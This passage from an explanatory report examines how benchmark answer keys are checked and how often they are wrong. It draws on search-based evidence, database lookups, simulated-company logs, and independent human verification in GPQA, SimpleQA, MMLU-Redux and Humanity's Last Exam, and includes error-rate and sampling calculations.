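A builder can look for evidence after a question pack is finished. A program turns each question into a search query and collects a few pages. A model then reads the pages and decides whether they support the keyed answer, contradict it or do neither. The query should not contain the keyed answer, since a search for "Sydney capital of Australia" favours pages that mention Sydney.

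Tests by Do and colleagues give an idea of how well checking against outside evidence could work. Language models answered the IRB questions first from memory and then with five documents found by a search program. On questions that required one step, GPT-4.1 mini rose from 11.1% correct to 80.6%, and GPT-5 from 39.4% to 83.5%. The cheaper model with documents did about twice as well as the stronger one without them. This is a good reason to prefer a search to another opinion from memory, at least for obscure facts. But the searches covered a prepared collection that contained the right pages, and searching the open web would be harder.

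Failed searches often cause wrong verdicts. GPT-5 answered 82.7% of questions correctly when the search had found every document it needed, but only 55.4% when it had not. In the second case, it answered 18.1% of questions incorrectly and declined to answer the remaining questions. A builder who finds no evidence for an answer therefore has a reason to search again, but not proof that the key is wrong.

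Searching did much less to expose false premises. Do and colleagues altered a name, date or similar detail in some questions and told the models that they could reply "False premise question". Even with the retrieved documents, GPT-5 gave that reply to only 50.5% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 mini to 1.5%. A checker with this weakness could confirm that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize but miss the false claim that he won it for relativity.

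### Looking up values and calculating answers

A database check starts with a thing and a property, such as "Australia" and "capital". The program fetches the stored value, compares it with the answer in the key and reports a match, a mismatch or a missing entry. If the answer is a name or a number, no model has to judge the result. Turning the question into the right lookup is the difficult part, because "Georgia" may be a country or an American state, and a property may mean something narrower than its label suggests.

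When an answer isn't recorded anywhere, a program can sometimes calculate it from published figures. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) does this for questions that require both web research and arithmetic. Its program chooses a subject from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and fetches figures from there or from specialist sources such as company filings. For a mountain, it might use the height to calculate the air pressure at the summit. A model writes the question only after the program has calculated the answer, and describes the mountain through clues instead of naming it.

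Experts judged 268 of the 354 finished questions valid (76%). The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| A database value was wrong or outdated | 30 |
| The question was ambiguous or its clues fitted more than one thing | 24 |
| The model invented or overstated a claim | 19 |
| The question identified the wrong thing | 9 |
| A clue attached a neighbouring thing's property to the target | 4 |

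The table shows how an item can be faulty even when its calculation is correct. For example, one Wikidata property records that researchers have found a compound in an organism, but the model wrote that the organism produced the compound, which is a stronger claim. Another entry places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the question stated that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

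Of the 30 database faults, 22 were in financial questions, where figures change every quarter. The program checks each answer by repeating the calculation with the same stored value, so it doesn't detect outdated figures. Lee and colleagues propose repeating the calculation with current data. The count of other faults is less certain, since the two experts disagreed on 38 of the 159 questions they both judged, mostly over ambiguity and invented claims. One of the researchers made the final decision.

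Lee and colleagues also discard questions that the generator answers correctly too often. As with Li and Huang's fortune-telling questions, this filter may have raised the share of faulty questions among those left, so more than 76% of the questions may have been valid before filtering.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on which model did the filtering. From the same candidate questions, gpt-oss-120b kept 113 and Llama 4 Maverick kept 193. Both models kept 89 of these questions, and the keyed answers to all 89 were identical because the program had fixed them before either filter ran. The result confirms that filtering doesn't change the keys, but it doesn't show that the keys are correct, since an outdated revenue figure would also have matched.

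### A source that cannot be out of date

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) avoids errors in the source by asking questions about an invented company. A program simulates the company's sales, policy changes and other events, which fill its databases and documents. A hidden log records every operation. The models under test are given the databases and documents and must answer questions about them. Each keyed answer is the output of a database query.

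A query that runs is not necessarily right, as the gap between execution and acceptance in PIPE-Cypher's baseline showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore audit each query in four ways:

- The answer must agree with the log's record of what the simulation wrote.
- The query must read the authoritative tables, not old copies.
- Its filters and calculations must follow the rules that produced the data.
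- Adding rows to an old copy must leave the answer unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues discard any task that violates one of these conditions and label the rest. A task is "log-verified" if one of the audits directly confirms its answer. It is "corroborated" if its only support is a hint, which is a note on querying the data correctly that a model wrote when it designed the event. It is "unverified" if no audit applies. Unverified tasks stay in the benchmark, and they do not report how many of the 256 tasks have each label. A team can still use the labels to score a model with and without the unverified tasks and see whether its conclusion changes.

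One question was how many Bronze loyalty members a coffee chain had on 21 August 2026. The first version of the query counted 880, but it read a table that the company had overwritten on 26 August. The log showed the change, and a snapshot of the earlier data gave 826. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 runs, so a self-consistency test with that model would have confirmed the wrong key. Zhang and colleagues also take the high agreement between strong models and the finished keys (up to 94% after allowing for differences in format) as confirmation that the keys are right, but their own example is a reason to trust the log more than the agreement.

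This method works only because the log of a simulated business, such as a coffee chain, determines which answers are correct. For questions about the real world, such as the capital of Australia, a benchmark builder has to rely on a source that might be wrong.

### Errors in the source, second answers and the judge

For *LiveRAG*, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) screened web pages by having a model score them on qualities including factuality, credibility and freshness, and wrote questions only from pages that scored well enough. This should remove advertisements and obviously old pages. But the factuality score measures whether a page contains factual information suitable for questions, and a model that sees only the page may not recognise an error that is stated confidently. Checking a second page helps only if its writer did not copy the first.

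An item backed by a correct source can still become false later. In some IRB questions, Do and colleagues replace a date with a phrase such as "9 months ago", counted from 29 September 2025, and they give that reference date to the models under test. Reusing these questions without the reference date changes their meaning.

Evidence for one answer also does not rule out others. If the key to "Which country borders France?" is "Spain", any atlas supports the key, but Belgium is also correct. A database can reveal the other answers if its list of neighbours is complete. For questions based on ordinary text, builders usually ask a model whether another answer exists. All 24 ambiguous questions in the table above had passed a check for ambiguity.

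Models also judge most of the matches between text and answer, and a judge that misreads the page can accept a wrong key. The formula from the self-consistency tests applies here, with f as the share of wrong keys that the judge accepts. Evidence should lower f, because the judge has to interpret a page instead of recalling a fact. A builder can measure f by inserting known wrong keys and counting how many the judge accepts.

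### The Sydney item and a disputed river

The checks give different results for a plainly false answer and a disputed one. The world's longest river, for example, is disputed. Most reference works name the Nile, but the Amazon is longer by some measurements, because a river's length depends on where a surveyor places its source and mouth.

| Check | Capital of Australia, keyed "Sydney" | Longest river in the world, keyed "Nile" |
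|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations | Passes if the generator copies a true but irrelevant sentence about Sydney | Passes with an accurate quotation from a page that favours the Nile |
| Searching afterwards | Should fail, because pages on the subject name Canberra | Depends on which pages the search finds |
| Database lookup | Fails, because the stored capital is Canberra | Depends on which lengths the database stores |
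| Calculation | Does not apply | Picks whichever river has the greater stored length |

A generator that writes from an article about Australia would probably not produce the Sydney item, and preventing such items is the main benefit of giving it a document. For an existing item, the database lookup is the safest of these checks because it requires no judgement once the program has identified the country and the property.

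Sources disagree about which river is the longest, but a pass-or-fail verdict on that question hides the dispute. A search-based checker can reveal it if the judge is allowed to report that sources conflict. The benchmark's builder can then drop the question or narrow it, for example by asking which river a named encyclopedia lists as the longest.

### Cost per item

The published costs can be compared only roughly, because they cover writing the items as well as checking them and the projects used different models. Do and colleagues spent about $18 on 1,838 questions, or about one cent each. Shashidhar and colleagues spent less than $15 on their seven MMLU subjects. The standard errors they report imply about 5,500 questions, which would make the cost less than 0.3 cents each. BenchMaker's self-checked items cost 0.4 cents each, so checking against outside evidence is not necessarily more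 expensive than self-checking.

Majurski and Matuszek report $16 for an average run with GPT-4.1, split about evenly between writing the questions and testing models on them, but this does not give a cost per item. The published figures for SynthCorp are times rather than dollar amounts. Preparing and running the smallest coffee-shop simulation took 27 minutes and supported 37 tasks, while the largest took 11.6 hours and supported 62.

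A pack of 40 questions like Koc's would cost 40 cents at one cent each. Looking up 40 capitals in a free database would cost almost nothing once someone had written the program. The larger expense is probably the labor of finding suitable sources and reading the items on which the key and the evidence disagree.

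## Human-curated and human-verified benchmarks

Calling a benchmark "human-written" or "human-curated" doesn't mean that anyone has checked its answers, though builders often use these terms to suggest that the answers are right. An author who writes a question and its keyed answer may misremember a fact, like the researcher who entered the muon's mean lifetime as its half-life. A curator selects and edits existing questions, and copies any errors in their keys. Testing factuality requires verification, in which someone other than the author works out the answer from evidence and compares it with the key.

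Verification is also weaker when the verifier sees the keyed answer first, because judging whether an answer is believable is much easier than working it out independently. The most careful benchmarks therefore hide the key until the verifier has answered.

### Checking without seeing the key

GPQA, the graduate-level science test that Ding's students used, has an unusually thorough review procedure (Rein et al., 2023). Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. A second specialist in the same field answered each question without the answer key, then saw the key and the author's explanation and commented on them. The author could revise the question before another specialist did the same. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried to answer the question with free use of the web, to show whether a determined searcher could find the answer.

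The specialists chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. A specialist can get a hard question wrong even when its key is right, so the remaining 26% does not measure how many keys are wrong. But it does mean that many keyed answers lacked full support from the specialists.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, mainly ones that both specialists answered correctly and most of the non-specialists missed. Agreement between two specialists who work separately is strong evidence that the answer key is correct. If one specialist would arrive at a particular wrong key 10% of the time, two would both do so only 1% of the time, provided they don't rely on the same mistaken source.

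In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because models' scores were so high that they could hardly rise further. Such scores are indirect evidence that most of the answer keys are right, because models could match many wrong keys only by sharing the question writers' errors or by memorising the published answers.

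*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions. It is closer to Koc's packs because its questions are short and factual. A paid trainer wrote each question and supplied a web page as evidence for the answer. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if the two answers agreed.

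To estimate the remaining error, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and 94.4% of the answers matched the key. The researchers read the other 56 and attributed about half of the mismatches to mistakes by the third trainer or the program that compared the answers. The other half had real faults, such as an ambiguous question or contradictory sources. This gives an estimated error rate of about 3%, with a sampling margin of about one percentage point either way. The estimate misses any faulty question on which all three trainers relied on the same wrong page.

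Google researchers later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas et al., 2025), partly because some answer keys were incorrect. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources. Some errors will therefore get through even when two people independently agree on an answer.

### An audit of curated exam questions

MMLU, the set of exam questions that MMLU-Pro is based on, went through much less checking. Students collected its 14,042 questions from free online sources, and the documentation has little detail on how they prepared the answer keys.

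*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions reviewed by 14 experts, with 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's original source and checked, in order, whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the answer key.

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions examined. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer key (the paper gives both 30% and 33%), and about 15% were unclear. Many of the questions with wrong keys were easy, such as one about what a pandemic is. A virologist would be unlikely to get these wrong, which suggests that the errors arose when someone converted a textbook's questions into data.

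Other subjects had different faults. In some chemistry questions, the conversion turned part of the question into option A and lost option D. Such an item still has four options and a valid answer letter, so it would pass a schema check. The answer key for a logic question marked (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct but the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that was missing from the item.

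Across the whole sample, more than 9% of the questions were faulty, but Gema and colleagues estimate that the rate for MMLU is 6.49%. The two figures differ because the sample gives every subject equal weight, whereas MMLU has far more questions in some subjects than in others. To correct for this, they weight each subject's error rate by its size:

overall rate = Σ (questions in the subject / all questions) × (error rate in the subject).

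The lower result means the smaller subjects tended to have more faults. The rate covers every type of fault, so the share of wrong answer keys is lower still.

Experts do not always agree on what counts as a fault. Three annotators judged the same questions in five of the subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured how well they agreed on whether a question was faulty, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology, so other experts might have found a somewhat different figure from 57%.

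Gema and colleagues also conclude that the faults change model rankings, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology, but it placed 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models and first among only ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth place to a tie for first with three others. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and one correct answer separated the four leaders from the models in fifth place.

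GPT-4's score on questions about human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted. Under the formula for model scores, faulty questions could cause that drop only if they made up at least 84% of the set, far more than in virology, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

Gema and colleagues tested whether four leading models of the time could find the faulty questions in the full set. Claude 3 Opus did best when it also received five paragraphs from Wikipedia. It found 83% of the faulty questions, but most of the questions it flagged were sound. Its F2 score, which counts both missed faults and false alarms but gives more weight to missed faults, was 41.9 out of 100. GPT-4o found only 35% of the faulty questions with the same help. Newer models should do better, but a benchmark builder who relied on Claude 3 Opus would still have needed experts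 to sort the real faults from the false alarms.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the filter for hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. HLE has many more qualified authors than MMLU had curators. Each question came with an answer and a written explanation.

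Several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, first answered each question. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and reviewers chose the final set.

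The instructions did not require reviewers to verify an explanation in full if doing so would take more than five minutes, which it often would for a question at this level. Most of the work was therefore expert authorship and curation, with full verification only on samples.

The filter makes this gap more serious. Suppose that a share e of the submitted questions have wrong keys and that the models always "fail" these questions, because they never give the false answer in the key. If the models also fail a share q of the sound questions, the wrong-key rate among the questions that pass is

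e′ = e / (e + (1 − e)q).

With e = 5% and q = 10%, the filter keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys in every 1,000, but only 95 of the 950 sound questions. About 34% of the remaining questions (50/145) have a wrong key. This share rises as models improve, because they fail fewer sound questions.

| Sound questions that the models fail | Wrong-key rate before the filter | Wrong-key rate after the filter |
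|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 2% | 5% | 72% |

The real effect is smaller when models make the same mistake as the author, because the filter then removes the question. It could be larger when authors keep revising a question until every model "fails", which may happen because the question has become hard or because its key has become wrong.

HLE later estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of its public set. If the same share of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter had wrong keys, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 2.9% of the 70,000 attempts. Contributors who made mistakes in only about 3% of attempts could therefore have produced a set with this many doubtful answers. The calculation is rough, since an attempt may be a second try at the same question and a disputed key may be right.

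Builders can avoid most of the damage by verifying questions after the filter. If a verifier who cannot see the key confirmed 95% of the true keys and 5% of the false ones, the wrong-key rate would fall from 34% to 2.7%. SimpleQA also verified questions after filtering them. Its question writers had to write questions on which at least one of four model responses was wrong, but a second person then answered every question.

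### Why two audits of the same exam disagree

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It found that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that directly conflicted with published research. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*.

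One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. FutureHouse pointed out that oganesson would probably be a solid and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases do not include it. Another question asks how long a pharmacist may keep an opened single-dose ampule in a sterile environment. The key gives one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert concluded that this limit applies to vials and that the pharmacist must use an ampule immediately.

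HLE's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, 11 percentage points lower than in the earlier audit. They used several reviewers and let each question's author reply. When they instead counted every question to which a single reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%. The counting rule could therefore account for about 7 of the 11 points. The rest could come from chance, from the different selection of questions or from how each team judged the evidence.

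The makers have good reasons for using several reviewers. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions draw on their writer's own laboratory work, which outsiders cannot easily look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who searches for an ideal answer may reject the best one listed.

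But letting authors reply also has a drawback, because they had competed for prizes and co-authorship of the paper, and few people judge their own questions impartially. FutureHouse was not entirely impartial either, since it used its own research tools in the audit. The safest reading is that between about a fifth and a third of these answers are open to serious dispute. An answer that specialists cannot agree on is a poor basis for comparing models, even if its author turns out to be right.

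The 15.4% figure for the whole public set comes from separate audits. Before release, students from leading American universities fully solved two samples of 200 questions. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The first audit found common problems such as open-ended questions and rounded numbers, and the makers removed or revised similar questions before drawing the second sample. A sample of 200 questions has a sampling margin of about five percentage points either way.

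### HLE-Verified, HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tried to check the entire exam. Outside specialists first judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two teams of specialists separately proposed corrections. The in-house experts chose or combined these and certified 1,143 revised questions. They couldn't establish whether the remaining 689 questions were correct.

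| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and certified | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

This table does not show that 73% of HLE's answers are false. A revised question may have needed only a better explanation, and 10 of the 19 defect types that Zhai and colleagues list concern the explanation alone. The uncertain group includes questions from fields such as the humanities, where they considered correctness too hard to establish and made no repairs.

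The scores give a better estimate of how much of the exam was faulty. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose original question or answer was faulty. If both versions contain the same items and the whole gain came from the faulty ones, those items must make up between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the exam. This estimate is somewhat higher than the makers' 15.4%, but it also includes badly worded questions with correct answer keys.

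The higher scores do not prove that the new answer keys are right. Models helped identify suspect questions and sometimes proposed repairs, so if the experts accepted a mistake that many models share, the models' scores would also rise. A fairer test would be to have specialists solve a random sample of the revised questions without having seen the old keys or the models' answers.

The makers of HLE have also continued to revise it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a version called HLE-Rolling, which the Center for AI Safety updated on 17 September 2026 after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. It is meant to give researchers an alternative when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, which is the score a perfect model would get. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, that score is 84.6%.

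The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. This keeps the test useful for comparing strong models, but it repeats the filter's effect on a smaller scale unless the replacements were checked more strictly.

HLE-Diamond is a smaller set that Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as "refined and updated". It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. Readers cannot tell from "refined" how many people checked each answer or whether the checkers could see the answer key. They would need both facts, and an estimate of the remaining error, to treat the set as verified.

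Better scoring cannot make up for a wrong answer key. Artificial Analysis has a language model decide whether a response is equivalent to the keyed answer, which avoids the problems of exact match. "Humanity's Last Exam" uses a similar judge, which is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. This makes the scoring consistent, but the judge will mark a correct answer wrong whenever the key is false.

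### Platinum benchmarks

Wrong keys tend to collect among the questions that models fail, which can also help a builder find them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to clean 15 existing benchmarks. They ran several leading models on each benchmark and read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They then removed or corrected the faulty questions and called the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks.

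The same group later applied the method to all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. At least one model disagreed with the answer key on 219 of them. The researchers removed 110 of these, corrected the keys for 10 and confirmed the other 99. So they read only about 17% of the test, and more than half of those questions were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 rose to second place after this revision.

Like the search for suspect response patterns, the method misses any wrong key that all the models match. This is probably rare with human-written mathematics problems but a greater risk with model-written ones. A builder can guard against it by also reading a random sample of the questions on which every model agreed with the key.

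### How much a spot check can establish

A random sample is useful even when a builder has no other evidence about a set. The earlier calculation for 50 items without a wrong key works for any sample size n. It gives a 95% upper bound on the wrong-key rate of

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. The table also gives the bound for samples in which the reader finds one or two errors.

| Wrong keys found | 50 items | 150 items | 300 items |
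|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Even if a sample of 50 items contains no wrong keys, the wrong-key rate in the full benchmark could still be above 5%, enough to make a perfect model fail many of the 95% thresholds that Koc suggests. A clean sample of 150 gives much better protection. The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the benchmark, so a sample of 150 is about as informative for a set of 100,000 as for a set of 5,000. For a pack of 40, reading every item is simpler.

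These bounds assume that the reader recognises every wrong key. If the reader notices only half of them, the bound doubles, so a clean sample of 50 would rule out only rates above 11.6%. A reviewer who follows HLE's five-minute rule might notice even fewer on hard questions. The best safeguard is for the reader to answer each question before looking at the key, then look up any answer that differs from it.

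The sample must also be random. Generators often write items topic by topic, so a reader who checks only the first 50 may miss errors concentrated in a later topic. Correcting the errors in a sample improves only those items, so the error rate found before the corrections is still the one to use as an estimate for the rest.

### The cost of people

HLE offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. This is only a rough measure of cost, because the prizes went to at most 550 questions, many contributors worked for the chance of co-authorship, and the total leaves out the reviewers' time. By comparison, the generated questions in the IRB benchmark cost about one cent each, and the mathematics problems in CHASE cost about 8 cents each.

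Most of that difference reflects the difficulty of the questions. A research chemist's time is expensive, but almost anyone can look up who wrote *Frankenstein*. Suppose a reader earns $30 an hour and needs three minutes to answer a short factual question and check the source. Each item then costs $1.50 to check, a full pack of 40 costs $60, and a random sample of 150 costs $225. Checking still costs far more than generating, but the total is small for a smoke test.

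The builder of a large benchmark of easy questions can save money by having people read only the disputed items and a random sample of the rest. Builders can't save money this way on expert-level questions because, as HLE shows, people who can verify an answer may be almost as rare as people who can write the question, and they may need to read the same obscure papers.

### What a fair comparison would need

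The audits show that a question written by a human can still have an incorrect answer key. The figures below can't be ranked against each other because they come from different kinds of questions and use different definitions of a fault.

| Benchmark | Where the items came from | Checking before release | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Students collected existing questions | Poorly documented | 6.5% with any fault |
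| GSM8K | People wrote the problems | Not compared here | 9.1% removed or corrected |
| HLE | Specialists wrote the questions | Reviews of quality, with full solutions only for samples | 15.4% disputed |
| SimpleQA | Paid trainers wrote the questions | A second person answered each one without the key | About 3% |

Several of the model-written sets described earlier had fault rates in the same range. This doesn't show that generated questions are as reliable as human ones, because most of those sets had easier questions than HLE and some had already been filtered. Comparing SimpleQA's 3% with the fault rate of an unchecked generated pack wouldn't show that people write better questions either, because SimpleQA's second reader may account for most of the difference. A fair study would compare first drafts from both sources or give both sets the same checks.

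The study by Law and colleagues comes closest to comparing false keys in questions written by models and by people. One panel reviewed questions by GPT-4o and by specialists and found a similar number of factual errors in each set. The studies of reading questions and of Polish school tests also compared the two sources directly, but focused more on validity and difficulty.

No published study appears to compare how often human and model first drafts of short factual questions like Koc's have wrong answer keys when the topics are the same. There also appears to be no such study in Turkish or Japanese, the languages in which it would do most to explain Koc's low scores. A suitable study would give people and a generator the same topics and target difficulty, mix the questions together and have verifiers answer them without seeing the keys or knowing who wrote each question. It would need about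 750 questions from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6%.
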